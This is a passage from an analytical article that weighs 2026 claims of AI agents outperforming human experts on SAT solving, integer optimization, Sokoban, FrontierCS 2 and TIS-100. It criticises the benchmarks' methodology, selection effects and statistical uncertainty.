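| SATLUTION, three best versions | | 347, 345 and 344 |

Yu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and re-ran the human entries on their own machines. The winner solved seven more problems there than it had in the competition. If they had compared SATLUTION's 347 with the winner's official 327, SATLUTION's lead would have been 20 problems instead of 13.

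Whether a lead of 13 problems could be luck depends on how often the two solvers disagree, meaning that one solves a problem the other misses. The standard error of the lead is about the square root of the number of disagreements, so a lead of 13 is at least two standard errors if the solvers disagree on no more than 42 problems. That is plausible because both build on versions of the same human-written solver, Kissat. Even the third-best SATLUTION version led by ten, so choosing the best of several versions can't explain the whole result.

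The paper's description of the 2025 winners as "human-designed" is less convincing. According to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026), the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had also used language models to optimise an existing solver. The second-placed solver, which SATLUTION beat by 16 problems, may be the better human-designed comparison.

SATLUTION also relied on human work, although it is described as autonomous. The researchers wrote the evaluation software and an initial set of rules on correctness and solver design. In 20 early rounds without those rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower.

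### An AI-written winner in 2026

The next competition offered the official test that SATLUTION had lacked. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each main-track team had to contribute 20 problems that had not appeared in earlier competitions, so no developer could tune a solver to the whole test. Main-track solvers also had to supply a proof whenever they reported that a formula had no solution, and a single wrong answer or proof led to disqualification.

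According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers that AI had generated or tuned could enter under the same limits as other solvers, but they were ranked separately and could not win the regular prizes. Each track had a separate award for them.

Green and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, report that a solver assembled from more than a hundred AI-written programs "won the SAT track". This probably refers to a ranking on satisfiable problems, those that have a solution, because the parallel track had a similar ranking for unsatisfiable problems. It could also refer to a ranking of AI-written solvers only. SAtRes, a research group that competed that year, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the overall main track by solving 276 problems.

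An AI-written entry could not have won the regular prize whatever its score, so that result doesn't show that people still write the best general solver. A direct comparison needs the number of problems Green and colleagues' entry solved on the same machines.

The rules on combining solvers may also have helped the AI entry. Different solvers do well on different problems, and Green and colleagues note that a hypothetical "virtual best solver", which always picks the fastest existing solver for each formula, would have beaten the winner of every competition so far. Outside the cloud track, the competition bans entries that simply combine solvers from different groups, but it makes an exception for people who wrote every part themselves. A team with coding agents can write a hundred solvers, which few human teams could do.

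In the paper's main experiment, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, such as those from one software-checking tool. The agent could see results on 80% of the formulas in a family, and the researchers kept the other 20% for testing. Each solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce. One solver identified formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsolvable using the fact that there were more rooks than rows.

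For each family, the specialised solver was compared with the best of four past competition winners, a higher standard than any single winner. The specialised solvers matched or beat that standard on 64% of the families. On average they were 12 times as fast, or 5 times as fast when the time for checking the answers was included. The second figure is more useful because nobody should trust an unchecked answer from code that no person has reviewed. Both figures come from comparing a program that handles one kind of formula with programs that must handle all kinds. That is the right comparison for a company that solves the same kind of formula every day, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent is better than a human expert at writing a specialised solver.

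### Answers that need no leaderboard

If an algorithm's answer can be checked directly, part of a claim about it can be settled without comparing it to other software. Suppose someone has to pack parcels weighing 130 kilograms in total into boxes that hold 20 kilograms each. A list assigning every parcel to one of seven boxes proves that seven are enough, since anyone can add up the weights in each box. Six boxes hold only 120 kilograms, so seven is the minimum.

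The same two steps work for integer programming, in which a program chooses whole numbers that minimise a quantity subject to constraints. A valid solution shows that the minimum is no higher than the value it achieves, and a proved lower bound gives a value that the minimum can't be below. When the two values are equal, the solution is optimal. This is true whatever machine found it and however many attempts failed first, so the selection effect can't make the solution look better than it is.

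In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested an agent based on that OpenAI model on problems from public collections, choosing ones whose best answers were unknown. They included ten from MIPLIB, a standard collection of integer-programming problems, and ten from a collection of semidefinite problems, all of which the agent solved. The agent had an average of 30 minutes per problem and instructions to design a special algorithm for each.

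Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes three of the MIPLIB results, in which the agent proved a solution optimal in 11 to 34 minutes. In one case, conventional software had found the solution in 2019 after 11 hours, and the agent took 20 minutes to prove that no better one exists. The two times don't show which was faster, because finding a solution and proving it optimal are different tasks.

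Rybin also claims that the agent outperforms all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions. The results don't support so broad a claim, because Rybin chose problems that existing software had failed to solve, which is bound to make that software look bad. Conventional solvers finish many everyday problems in seconds, and an agent that takes half an hour to invent an algorithm would be slower on those. A fair test of speed would draw problems at random from the collections and run current solvers on the same machine with the same time limit. Rybin describes no such runs.

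The "nine years of work" that Rybin cites for the MIPLIB problems is also hard to interpret. Developers spent those years improving software for all kinds of problems, and it isn't clear that any expert had spent even a week designing an algorithm for one of these ten. The agent could search the internet, and Rybin acknowledges that in a few cases the optimal solution was already in the literature. The agent also used open-source software written by humans for some steps. These facts make the new proofs weaker evidence about the limits of human skill, though no less valuable.

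A much better solution to the stated problem can still serve the user's actual goal poorly. Rybin asked the agent to minimise the training error of an image-recognition network, with a small penalty for large weights. The resulting network classified every training image correctly but only 70% of new ones, compared with 85% for a network trained in the usual way.

### Which Sokoban solvers ran on the same machine

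In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a goal. Because the player can't pull, pushing a box into a corner that isn't a goal makes the level unsolvable. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes Soksolv, a solver that Claude agents wrote over 14 days. Healey wrote none of the code but set the rules, including bans on reading rival solvers' code and storing solutions to particular levels. A separate checker, which the agents could not edit, replayed every solution move by move.

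Soksolv solved 24 levels that no program had solved before. Those solutions are as easy to check as a packed box.

The ranking against other solvers is less secure. Healey compared Soksolv with five rivals but re-ran only the strongest, Festival, on the same hardware. The results for the other four came from earlier publications, perhaps on slower machines. This matters little for the claim to first place, as long as Festival is the strongest of the five, but it would matter a lot for any claim about how many times faster Soksolv is than one of the other four.

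With ten minutes per level, Soksolv solved ten more levels than Festival on one standard collection of 3,272 and 18 more on another of 10,043. Those leads are 0.3% and 0.2% of the levels. Healey had used both collections during development, so the agents could keep changes that happened to help on those levels. The ban on stored solutions does not prevent this subtler kind of overfitting. Running both solvers on levels published after Soksolv was finished would show how much of the lead remains.

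### FrontierCS 2: beating the authors' own code

Research papers offer many more human opponents, because researchers often release working code. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned such code into a benchmark of 48 tasks, ranging from databases to robotics. For nearly every task, they deleted the code for a paper's main contribution and left the rest of the program intact. An agent has to write a replacement that beats the deleted code. The tasks come from slightly fewer than 48 papers, because a few tasks share a paper and one is an original code-breaking challenge.

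The agent has five hours and no internet access, so it can't download the authors' code. Whenever it submits a version, a private judge returns a score on a set of development cases and the number of cases that met each target. At the end, the agent chooses one version, which the judge tests on a final set with new cases, such as different database queries.

To pass, the chosen version must meet every target on every final case. This rule is severe because a program with an independent 98% chance of meeting its targets on each of 24 cases would pass only 62% of the time. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of a task on which Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of any model but failed because of two of the 24 test articles.

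But the targets are not always stricter than the published results. In SVG-EAR, a task based on a method for generating AI videos faster, a new version must take at most 96% of the published method's time, but its scores on three measures of image quality only have to stay close to the published ones. A program can therefore count as beating the original while producing slightly worse images. No agent passed this task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest, with videos that were faster to make on every clip and better on average, but the image quality on two clips fell outside the limits.

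Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%, and no agent passed any of 16 others. Faisal lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 passes each in December. With one run per task, the standard error of the pass rate is about 7 percentage points, so Opus's two-task lead is weak evidence that it is better. In the October paper, Argon had passed fewer than half of the tasks, or at most 23. Google's service had refused two of its runs, but those can't account for the whole increase, so results from a single run per task are evidently not very repeatable.

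Some of the winning programs contain real ideas. QuarterPIR lets someone look up an entry in a database without the server learning which one. In the original version, every reply includes many values, but the user needs only one. Asking for that value alone would reveal the user's previous lookup. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the values with two checksums, from which the user can work out the one they need. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller. Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only by reading the code. Another model had scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving.

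In other cases the agent won by giving up something the test did not measure. BBQ is a circuit that decides which data packet a network switch should send next. Claude's version was faster than the published circuit at every size tested, but it took up the most space of the three passing circuits and could not handle sizes as large as the published circuit was designed for.

### Expert solutions to 100 scientific programs

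The same model succeeded much more often in a test with a simpler rule. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reports that agents had up to 12 hours to improve each of 100 working scientific programs. They could use development data, but hidden test cases determined the final score. An agent won if its program scored higher than the expert solution.

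| | FrontierCS 2 | 100 scientific programs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | authors' software without its key part | a working program |
| Time limit | 5 hours | up to 12 hours |
| Rule | every target on every final case | higher score than the expert's |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 of 48 (58%) | 86 of 100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol won on 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Claude beat the expert by more than five points on 72 tasks, so its result doesn't depend on narrow wins. But each system ran only once per task, so Claude's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol could easily be due to chance.

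The difference between 58% and 86% doesn't mean that scientific programs are easier to beat than the code from computer science papers. In FrontierCS 2, most runs with a higher total score than the authors' code still missed at least one target, so counting wins by total score would have raised the agents' results there too. The agents might have done better still with 12 hours and a working program to start from.

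The bigger uncertainty about the 86 wins is how strong the opponents were. EconoTimes doesn't identify the experts or report how long they worked. An "expert" solution could be one that a specialist tuned for months or one that a competent programmer wrote in an afternoon, and beating the first would be a much greater achievement.

### Does one published program show the best that experts can do?

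Researchers write code for a paper to show that an idea works, and they seldom have a reason to spend another week making it 4% faster. An agent in FrontierCS 2 has only one goal, which is to beat the published measurements. It may already know the paper from its training data, and after each attempt the judge reports how many development cases meet the targets. The researchers had to come up with the idea and had no such targets. Given the same five hours and feedback, they could probably improve some of their own programs.

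SAT solvers are much harder to beat, because people have competed for decades to make them faster and can build on each other's code. University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* records an award to Armin Biere for open-source solvers that became the basis of many SAT Competition winners. Beating such a winner is strong evidence of skill, but an AI system that starts from the same code, as SATLUTION did, only has to add the last improvement.

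People may not have reached their limit even after years of competition. In the puzzle game TIS-100, players write programs for a grid of twelve tiny processors, each with room for 15 lines of code. The game counts the cycles, processors and instructions each program uses. Players have spent about ten years improving their solutions on a public leaderboard.

For Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models attempted 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes for each. The models did not receive the leaderboard. They found 133 new "frontier points", meaning solutions that no human solution on the leaderboard as of 15 October 2026 had equalled or beaten on all three counts.

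A program can be a frontier point without setting a record. Suppose one player's program has 100 cycles, 8 processors and 40 instructions, and another's has 140 cycles, 5 processors and 25 instructions. A new program with 120 cycles, 6 processors and 30 instructions is a frontier point, although it isn't the best on any count. Players who care mainly about records have little reason to look for such compromises. The models set only three outright records, all for cycles, and found nothing new on 37 of the 55 puzzles. The best model scored 78 on Wincon's scale of closeness to the human records, where 100 means matching them.

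Within days of seeing the models' programs, players had improved on most of them. The old leaderboard had therefore understated what people could achieve with a new target and a new idea to work from. But the players started from the models' solutions, so their improvements don't show that they would have found the same programs alone. Later entrants in the AtCoder contests also beat programs that would have won on the day.

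A fairer comparison would give a human expert the same starting code, feedback and time as the agent. RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark that Mang and colleagues mention, compares agents with human experts given equal time. This is expensive, since FrontierCS 2 alone would need specialists in 13 fields, but even a small sample of tasks would help. If the original developers, given five more hours, also beat their published code on half of the tasks, Claude's 58% would look like ordinary progress on unfinished programs. If they rarely did, the 58% would be strong evidence that the agent can outdo experts in their own field.
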